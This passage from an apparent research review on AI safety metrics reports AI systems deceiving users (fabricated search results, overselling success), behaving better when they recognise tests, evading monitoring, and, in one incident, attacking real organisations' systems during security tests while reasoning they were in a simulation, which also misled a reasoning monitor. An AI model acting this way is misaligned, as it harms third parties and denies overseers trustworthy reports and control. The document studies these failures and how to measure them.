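It is also unclear whether including model size contributed to the improvement. Kearns fitted the same kind of statistical model without size and found very similar capabilities. The three largest explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation without size, and 41%, 36% and 14% with it. Adding size improved two measures that weigh fit against complexity, but slightly worsened the measures of fit alone. The better predictions may therefore come mainly from allowing for error in each benchmark.

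Stewart and colleagues' result is the better argument for combining structure with fitting, because specifying which questions belong together consistently improved predictions. This should help most when there are few past models, as is usual in safety. Neither study's structure describes how a model's behaviour leads to harm, so neither score is mechanistic in the way the copyright liability estimate is.

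Scale may also be a poor choice of known cause for a safety score. Kearns tested only reasoning problems, on which larger models reliably do better. The relation between jailbreak resistance and capability seems to vary with the models in the sample, and a score based on that relation could be inaccurate when it changes.

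## Forecasting how often GPT-5-series models misbehave after release

Researchers usually check composite safety scores against other test scores. Williams and colleagues instead used a fitted metric to forecast how often a new model, GPT-5.4, would misbehave in ChatGPT, and then counted how often it did. They also made two rival forecasts, which show how much the fitting added.

### Three forecasts for one model

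The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve sensitive or disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the others involve deception, such as inventing the result of a web search. A GPT-5 model with fixed instructions graded the latest reply in each sampled conversation. The sample for GPT-5.4 was about 700,000 conversations from two weeks in March 2026.

The fitted forecast was the line that converts a model's failure rate on challenging prompts into a real rate. OpenAI had such prompts for nine of the 20 kinds. The second forecast, deployment simulation, was the failure rate when GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply in old conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The third assumed that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. These are the rates per 100,000 replies for the nine kinds that all three forecasts cover:

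| Misbehaviour | Actual | Simulation | Fitted line | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
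| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Simulation was closer to the actual rate than the fitted line in six of the nine cases. The no-change forecast, which ignores the test results and copies the old rates, was closer than the line in five cases and only slightly less accurate in the other four. On a geometric average, simulation was off by a factor of 1.5, the no-change forecast by 1.6 and the fitted line by about 3.

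Simulation did not beat the no-change forecast overall. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how improbable each forecast made the observed counts. For rare events, the penalty for forecasting a rate p when the true rate is q is approximately

q · ln(q/p) − q + p

This gives common misbehaviour more weight. GPT-5.4 presented information as true, after indicating in its reasoning that it was not, 322.3 times per 100,000 replies. Simulation predicted 127.2, which is 2.5 times too low. For calculator hacking, the fake searches that first appeared with GPT-5.1, it predicted 1.7 when the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. Yet the penalty is about 105 points for the first error and about 73 for the second (counting rates per 100,000). Without the first error, simulation would have had the better average. Its forecast for lying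 about tools was very close, at 198.2 against an actual rate of 206.8, even though GPT-5.2's rate had been only 65.0.

The comparison with the fitted line is also less secure than a count of six out of nine suggests. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts in March, before anyone could know the outcomes, and in those forecasts simulation's advantage over the line was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). In April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes, they made the simulation more realistic, and its advantage became statistically significant (p = 0.006). After looking at the outcomes, they found and corrected a mistake in the fitted estimates, which improved the line's forecasts and weakened simulation's advantage (p = 0.047). They therefore don't treat the final result as confirmatory.

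In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report a median error of 1.5-fold across the GPT-5-series forecasts and a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of predicted and actual rates. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any sensible forecast will reflect this. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing changes.

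### Which way the rates would move

Simulation was better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, there were 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold among the nine rates. Simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so for 7 (54%).

Much of the difference between simulation and the prompts comes from the extremism test, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the test could only predict a tie. This accounts for three of the prompts' six mistakes. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7 of 10. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, about what guessing would achieve.

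Before a release, a developer can see where the forecast differs from the old model's rate, but can't know which rates will actually change a lot. For GPT-5.4, the rate forecast by simulation differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5-fold in eight of the 20 categories. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), simulation predicted a fall but the rate rose.

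The study's predictions of direction avoid part of this problem because they compare simulated rates for both the new model and the old one. If the simulation makes harassment look too rare for both models, the comparison is still fair. A developer could also correct the forecasts by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. For harassment this gives 54 instead of 36.5, much closer to the actual 63.4. Over the nine categories, it would have reduced the average error from 1.48-fold to 1.38-fold. This correction was calculated after the fact on one release, so the method would need testing on another.

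### Three past releases per line

Each of the nine lines is fitted to the same three older models. With three points, the correlation between test results and real rates must be at least 0.997 for the slope to differ significantly from zero.

The published rates are enough to redo most of the fits, and two of the fitted lines have negative slopes when they should be positive. For sexual content, the slope is about −1, so a model that fails the test twice as often gets half the predicted rate. GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of these prompts, up from 3.9% for GPT-5.2. This correctly indicated an increase, but the line predicted a fall from 88.7 to 53.9, and the actual rate was 110.2. The slope for violent wrongdoing is about −0.6.

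For extremism there was nothing to fit, because all three older models passed every prompt. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researchers added half a failure to each count. The adjusted results could then differ between models only if the number of prompts differed, which has nothing to do with how the models behave.

This is good evidence against converting test scores into real rates using a fit to only a handful of releases. It is much weaker evidence against fitted metrics in general, since lines fitted to 50 models might have had sensible slopes. More data is available for some questions. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of failure. The task is to predict misbehaviour from the training data before training begins. In its proposed method, a language model rates how strongly the data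 encourage misbehaviour, and a simple fitted model combines this rating with how common the failure is and how prone the original model was to misbehave. Including the original model's tendency seems wise, given how well the no-change forecast did for GPT-5.4.

### Why simulation missed

A simulated rate can be wrong because the conversations have changed or because the simulation treats the model differently from the real product. After the release, Williams and colleagues could separate these by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations:

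forecast / actual = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / actual)

The first factor shows the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations, and the second shows that of the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, the environment alone must therefore account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since replaced it.

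Changes in the conversations mattered less, but these models all belong to one series and people used them in similar ways. A new tool or a much more capable model could change what people ask far more. Misbehavior rates also changed while a single model was in use, typically by more than the typical difference between successive models. Using only the latest conversations might therefore improve the forecasts, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods.

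Tools are harder to simulate than chat, because a coding agent may read files or send requests hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the forecast is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They showed a GPT-5.4-based judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. At first the judge picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had the original transcript, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

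People outside OpenAI can also count failures if they have transcripts. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe overselling of success in around 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in about another 2%. A few thousand sessions are plenty to measure failures this common, whereas OpenAI puts the limit of its own simulations at about one failure in 200,000 messages.

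Simulation estimates the rate directly, so its success is not evidence for mechanistic metrics. A mechanistic forecast of calculator hacking might multiply the share of conversations that need arithmetic, the chance that the model uses its browser to do the arithmetic, and the chance that it then presents the result as a search. The study included no such forecast, so we don't know whether one would have come closer to 35.2 than simulation did.

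### Tests that models recognise

Another advantage of simulation is that models rarely recognise it as a test. Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in GPT-5.2.

In the first, the sorting exercise, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all conventional tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones (5.4%). Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The exercise measures what a model can detect when asked, but the model may not have reasoned about tests during the conversation itself.

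The other two measures are based on the model's written reasoning. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. "Metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about oversight, appeared in 62% and 76% of samples from these tests and 0.12% of real conversations. All the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

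Newer models seem to be more aware of being tested. According to the AI publication Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned evaluation in its reasoning much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes down less of its reasoning. Forkast reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

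Awareness of being tested sometimes clearly changes what a model does. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Anthropic also declined to publish full results from one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested and the company did not trust the results to reflect its real behaviour (system card, quoted in Willison 2025).

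*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the latest figures, which come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the model's internal state during simulated conversations, and a judge decided whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, the 43% figure can't be used to correct a safety score.

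Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give more direct evidence of how that awareness affects its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, in which weakening internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model talk less about being tested and misbehave more. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, a similar intervention on the later Claude Mythos Preview made the model more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

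Researchers can also tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without telling them at the start that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
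| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This was a quick experiment with one task, and peralice calls it tentative, but it shows how awareness could make a fitted metric unreliable. If every model behaved twice as well in tests as in use, the fitted weights would correct for the difference and the forecasts would still be right. The forecasts go wrong when the effect of awareness changes from one model to the next. Fable 5.2 cheats about 7.6 times less often than Fable 5.1 on the labelled version of the task, but only 1.7 times less often without the label.

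Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

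These results fit together reasonably well, since peralice's extra line also revealed what the benchmark measured. If a model's guess about a test's purpose is what matters, test designers can't apply one standard correction for awareness, because they would need to know what each model thinks each test is for. The same problem applies to any factor of a mechanistic metric that comes from a test.

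### From a model to the system built around it

Even a model that behaves the same in tests and in use may be safe in one product and unsafe in another. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model, S is the scaffolding (instructions, memory, tools and user interface), and C is the context, including the users and whoever oversees them. In a hypothetical example, two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. In one, the model answers immediately. In the other, the software makes it ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first. A test of the model alone gives both clinics the same score, although the second system is clearly safer.

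The argument shows that a model's score can't determine a system's behaviour in general, but not how large the difference usually is. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three models with four kinds of instructions, in 180 conversations. Two people who didn't know which instructions the model had received rated, from 0 to 2, how well its answers helped users check them. Instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o, a much older model, stayed at 0.33 with all four kinds. The study was small, with about 15 conversations for each combination of model and instructions, and it measured helpfulness to users rather than harm. But if the same scaffolding helps one model and not another, nobody can correct a model's score by adding a fixed amount for the scaffolding.

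OpenAI's replay of GPT-5.4 on its own conversations gives a better idea of how large the effect could be. The replay used the same model and conversations as the real deployment, so it differed mainly in the software around the model. That difference changed the rate of calculator hacking at least eightfold.

Developers often test the model without the product's other safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the challenging-prompt tests are run this way to make sure that the model itself is safe enough, and that their error rates don't represent average traffic. Still, OpenAI found that improving the model on tests built from a long-running agent's failures also made it behave more safely in use. That supports using tests to find and fix problems, which is easier than forecasting how often they will occur.

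Forecasts from a fitted metric can also become wrong when safeguards change. Suppose a model goes along with 2% of harmful requests and a separate filter blocks 90% of those replies, so that 0.2% of requests succeed. If the company weakens the filter until it blocks only half, the rate rises to 1%, but the model's test score stays at 2%, so any forecast fitted to that score doesn't change. A mechanistic metric can include the filter's block rate as a separate factor. But the 90% may not hold for a new model, which may word its harmful replies in ways that the filter doesn't detect.

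## Risk calculated from a chain of failures: nuclear reactors and AI-assisted cyberattacks

A filter's block rate measures one step in the chain of events from a user's request to real damage. Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have multiplied the probabilities of steps like this to estimate how often reactors will have serious accidents, and enough accidents have happened since then to compare with the estimates. AI researchers have recently adapted the method, mostly to estimate how much damage attackers could do with AI's help.

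### From a power cut to a damaged core

The method is called probabilistic risk assessment. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explain that it answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? For reactors, the usual outcome of interest is core damage, which means that the fuel could release enough radioactive material to threaten public health if it escaped. For an invented reactor, the calculation might go like this:

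1. Choose an initiating event, a disturbance that could start an accident. Suppose the plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years on average, or 0.05 times a year.
2. Draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. Here the first branch is whether at least one of two backup generators starts. The second is whether staff restore power before the fuel overheats.
3. Draw a fault tree for each safeguard, working backwards from its failure to the causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient. Backup power fails if generator 1 AND generator 2 fail.
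4. Find a failure rate for each component from operating records, or ask experts if there are no records. Suppose each generator fails to start 1% of the time, and staff are too slow 10% of the time.
5. Multiply along every branch that ends in core damage, and add up the results for all initiating events.

The branch in this example gives

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0000005 per year

or one accident in 2 million years. A real assessment adds up thousands of such sequences.

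The figure assumes that the generators fail independently, so that both fail 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each generator's failures instead have a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, both fail 0.1% of the time for that reason alone. Separate failures add about 0.008%. The total is about 1 in 1,000, so core damage is almost 11 times as likely. Each generator still fails 1% of the time, so testing them one by one would not reveal the difference.

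The Fukushima plant in Japan had 13 backup generators. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) calculated that if each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years. In 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them at once.

Errors in the estimates for individual steps also compound. If five steps are each estimated to have a 50% chance of success, the estimated chance that all five succeed is 3%. If the true chance is 70% per step, the combined chance is 17%, more than five times as high, although each step's estimate was too low by a factor of only 1.4. If the errors were unrelated and equally likely to go in either direction, they would partly cancel, and the result would typically be off by a factor of about two. The most damaging errors are therefore those that push every estimate in the same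 direction.

### Calculated accident rates and real accidents

The first full assessment was the Reactor Safety Study, which a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen completed for the NRC in 1975. The team estimated that a reactor would have a core melt about once in 20,000 years. After critics attacked the study, the NRC commissioned a review and announced in 1978 that it did not regard the study's overall risk figures as reliable.

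American experience alone can't show whether the 1975 estimate was too low. Siu and colleagues count one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). At the 1975 rate, the chance of at least one accident in that time was about 17%. Later assessments of 61 American reactors gave rates from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year, with a median of 1 in 20,000. The observed rate is five times that median, but a single accident is compatible with underlying rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per year.

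The worldwide record is less favourable. Raju counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years, or about one every 1,900. The makers of three newer designs calculated rates between 1 and 7 in 10 million per reactor-year. Raju first treated all possible accident rates as equally likely, then updated on the record using Bayes' theorem. Even with Fukushima's three damaged reactors counted as one accident, this gave a probability of about 4 in 10²⁴ that the true rate was 1 in 10 million or lower.

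That rules out such a low rate for the reactors that produced the record, but the manufacturers made their claims about new designs. Raju argues that the conclusion holds even if safety improved exponentially over time. Still, nobody can check a claim about one new design by counting accidents, because by the rule of three it would take about 6 million reactor-years without an accident to show that the rate was below 5 in 10 million.

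The observed rate also depends on what one counts:

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reactor ever connected to a grid | 11 | 14,400 | 7.6 |
| Commercial reactors, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 5.2 |
| Commercial reactors, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 3.9 |
| Highest grade on the international accident scale | 4 | 14,500 | 2.8 |
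| Boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 15.8 |
| American light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 2.6 |

Raju prefers to count Fukushima as three meltdowns because all three reactors also contributed to the years of operation. That is right for calculating the average rate. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are closer to one observation than to three for judging how confident we should be in that average.

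Siu and colleagues object to using any of these counts for regulation, because doing so treats all reactors as interchangeable. Among American boiling-water reactors alone, calculated rates differ by a factor of about 20, and operators have made many safety improvements since Three Mile Island. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* gives some independent support for separating old and new experience, reporting that costly accidents became much less frequent after Chernobyl in 1986. But the rate then stayed roughly constant, so the record gives little reason to assume that reactors keep getting safer.

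### Finding weak points

Siu and colleagues also deny that risk assessments predict the future. A model of two fair dice gives 7 as the most likely total, and rolling a 12 doesn't refute it. This is a reasonable reply to someone who points to one accident, but a long series of 12s would be good evidence against the model. Regulators also use the total risk that these assessments calculate. The NRC's goal is a calculated core-damage rate below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

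A better defence is that the method finds weak points. The 1975 study showed that a small pipe break could contribute more to the risk than the large break that plants were designed to survive. Most engineers had not expected this. The study also drew attention to human error and to single causes that disable several safeguards. Four years later, the reactor at Three Mile Island lost coolant through a stuck valve, and its operators made the accident worse because they misunderstood what was happening. In 1990 a French study found that the risk while a reactor is shut down can be comparable to the risk at full power, and other countries then began to analyse shutdowns.

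This use of the method needs less accuracy. To find out how much a third generator would help, engineers calculate the risk with and without it. Many of the model's other errors affect both figures and largely cancel out.

Individual parts are also much easier to check than the total risk, because pumps and valves fail often enough for their failures to be counted. The NRC found that component failure rates in the assessments were generally consistent with experience. It also compared the calculated and observed reliability of five types of safety system. The two were reasonably close for four types, and there was too little data on the fifth.

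The analysts' choices can still change the total greatly. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, compared plants of the same design. Some events were supposedly 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway in Missouri than at its twin, Wolf Creek in Kansas. Watts Bar in Tennessee was originally calculated to be 13 times as likely to have an accident as its sister plant, but recalculation reduced the ratio to 2. Twin plants can differ in how well people run them, but such a large reduction suggests that much of the original difference probably came from the analysis.

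### AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur e-mail fraud to espionage by states. Many of the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk. Each model starts from a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. The researchers estimated four factors for each baseline (the numbers of attackers and attempts, the chance of success and the damage) from government and police data, security companies' reports and case studies. To get the chance of success, they multiplied together the chances that each step works, given that the previous one did. A specialist then reviewed each baseline.

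The risk estimates use information about AI from two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. The researchers ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and selected five. Experts then estimated each factor at each of the five difficulty levels. For ransomware attacks on small companies, there were ten factors, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with an uncertainty range.

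Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates twice, with a discussion in between. This took so much time that the researchers used human experts for only one of the nine attacks. For the other eight, they asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the estimates, assigning it five professional backgrounds.

For the ransomware attack, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. For example, if AI raises each of the four main factors by half, the expected damage rises fivefold.

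With the best AI of late 2025, expected damage was above the baseline for seven kinds of attack and below it for two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The decreases are partly an artefact of the shapes of the estimated ranges. Some baseline ranges had a long upper tail, which raises the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average even when they expected AI to make little difference. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which seems right.

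The benchmarks are also a poor guide to the steps that depend on deception. Neither tests how well an AI can deceive people, but the researchers used them because they had nothing better.

Another problem, raised by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, is that most current models treat their factors as independent, but an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. With ten factors, there are 45 pairs that might be related. Murray and colleagues partly address this by making each factor depend on a benchmark score. But if the experts misjudge what that score means in practice, their estimates for all the steps could be wrong in the same direction, which is the most damaging kind of error in a long chain.

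*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a larger Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The network can include defences and other influences that a simple chain leaves out, but it requires many more estimates. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes, for example, needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of those causes. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they have trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

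### What researchers have checked against real attacks

The baselines come from real attacks, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calibrates its cyberattack model with public incident data. The link between benchmark scores and attacks has much weaker support. A cybersecurity expert checked the simulated estimates for implausible values, and a comparison showed how closely they agreed with human experts' estimates, but both sets of estimates could be wrong.

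The standard test of a risk model is to compare its forecasts with what later happened. Jackson and colleagues report that AI risk modelling lacks this kind of validation. Validation is difficult partly because estimates of the damage from attacks vary widely between sources, and incident databases often don't record whether AI played a role. Comparisons with attacks that did not involve AI will also become harder as more attackers use it.

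Researchers could test some steps separately by having people attempt them with and without AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that such studies should eventually replace some of the expert judgement. These studies can only measure existing AI systems, though, and nobody can run a realistic trial of state espionage.

Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of annual damage but show that the same defence would reduce it most. A company could use that result to decide where to spend its security budget, but a regulator could not use it to determine whether the damage exceeds a dollar threshold. Models that cover only some kinds of attack tend to underestimate total damage, so they are better suited to comparing defences than to certifying that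 a system is safe.

### Weighting failures by frequency and severity

A much shorter chain can make an ordinary benchmark score more informative. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of tests failed. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying each failure rate by how common that kind of request is:

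failures per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of queries

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using the shares of requests in WildChat. The last column below follows from their formula.

| Kind of request | Not refused in the test | Share of queries | Failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
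| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The weighted results differ by a factor of about 800, although the test results differ by a factor of at most nine. Yu and colleagues give about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content. These figures do not follow from the formula and put the two categories in the wrong order. Like the copyright estimate, the calculation assumes that the model does as well with real requests as with test prompts.

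Weighting failures by frequency alone would give rare dangers almost no weight. A failure 1,000 times rarer than another has to be 1,000 times worse to count equally, so the severity scale largely determines the result. In the copyright example, replacing the mean damages with a high but possible $2.9 million would raise the expected yearly cost from about $13,600 to $1.25 million.

Yu and colleagues tried both kinds of weighting in a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The burden estimate would help a regulator decide where to intervene first, but a parent choosing between the two chatbots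 should look at the failure rates instead. The researchers did not observe any harm, so the figures describe only how many teenagers might be exposed to it.

### An accident that began with a test

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. One can describe the path to failure as an event tree:

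1. A test asks a model to break into a practice system.
2. The test environment is connected to the internet by mistake, although the model has been told that it is not.
3. The model is running without its usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard in such tests.
4. It dismisses signs that a system is real, or assumes without checking that it is allowed to attack a real one.
5. Nothing stops it in time.

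Anthropic initially found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. One incident consisted of four runs that attacked the same company, so the rate per 100,000 runs is 2.1 counting incidents and 4.3 counting runs. Fukushima's reactors involve the same choice of how to count. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed.

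The safeguards shared causes of failure. The same outside company had built all the test environments. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and the same claims led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Treating the model's judgement and this monitor as independent barriers would have badly underestimated the risk. The filters Anthropic uses for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

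All nine SaferAI models begin with a human attacker, so none of them contained this path. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new AI threats would need a different approach. Better measurements of the factors already in the models would not have helped, as with the new cause in the three-variable example.

Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in its models. But it had never tested the models on a security exercise that gave conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Anthropic therefore did not anticipate the incidents in its testing before release.

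A more systematic search might have found the combination of hacking skill and accidental internet access. Jackson and colleagues describe one such method, by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, that lists an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, then traces how these could lead to harm separately or together. It also works backwards from possible harms. However, the number of possible pairs is large, and someone still has to decide which ones deserve attention.

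Yu and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin for risks that a test leaves out, as engineers do when they design a bridge to carry more than its expected load. This works best when the missing risk is roughly proportional to the known risk, but multiplying an estimate of ransomware damage by ten does not help estimate how often a model will attack a company during a test.

Anthropic can now measure some of the links. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If everything else stayed the same, the lower rate would reduce the risk from this path by about 60%. However, before doing harm, the newer models always stated that they were in a simulation, and this time they were right, so the 30% may not apply to real systems.

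Keeping all tests off the internet would remove this path, but a similar accident has already happened in another way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a risk model that covered only accidents beginning with a faulty connection would have put the probability of this incident at zero.

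## Metrics read from a model's internal activations

The metrics so far mostly judge an AI model by what it writes or does, but researchers can also measure what happens inside it. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes thousands of numbers called activations, which may contain information that never appears in its text. Most safety metrics that use activations are fitted, though they can seem mechanistic because they draw on the process that produces the model's behaviour.

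### A weighted sum of activations

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For a prompt of n tokens, the basic version calculates

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b

Here x₁ is the list of activations at the first token, and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The product w·x₁ is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. If the score passes a threshold, the system flags the prompt.

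To build a probe for deception, researchers collect responses labelled honest or deceptive, record the activations, and fit the w and b that best separate the two groups. The probe is the same kind of weighted sum as the simplest fitted metric, with activations in place of test results. It also has the same weakness, so if most of the deceptive examples were about finance, the probe might detect finance instead of deception.

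An internal measurement does not by itself provide a model of how failure happens. An alarm on a temperature sensor inside a reactor core would still be fitted if its threshold were chosen from past accidents. The copyright liability estimate is mechanistic, even though calculating it doesn't require looking inside the chatbot. A probe would become part of a mechanistic metric only if researchers had tested how the activations it uses lead to the harmful behaviour.

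### Probes for lying

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published the best-known deception probe in 2025. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the same true statements after instructing it to be honest and after instructing it to be dishonest, and fitted the probe to tell the two situations apart. They set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive ones in a role-playing test.

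In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. The correction did not change the ranking of the responses, so a measure of ranking alone would not have revealed the problem.

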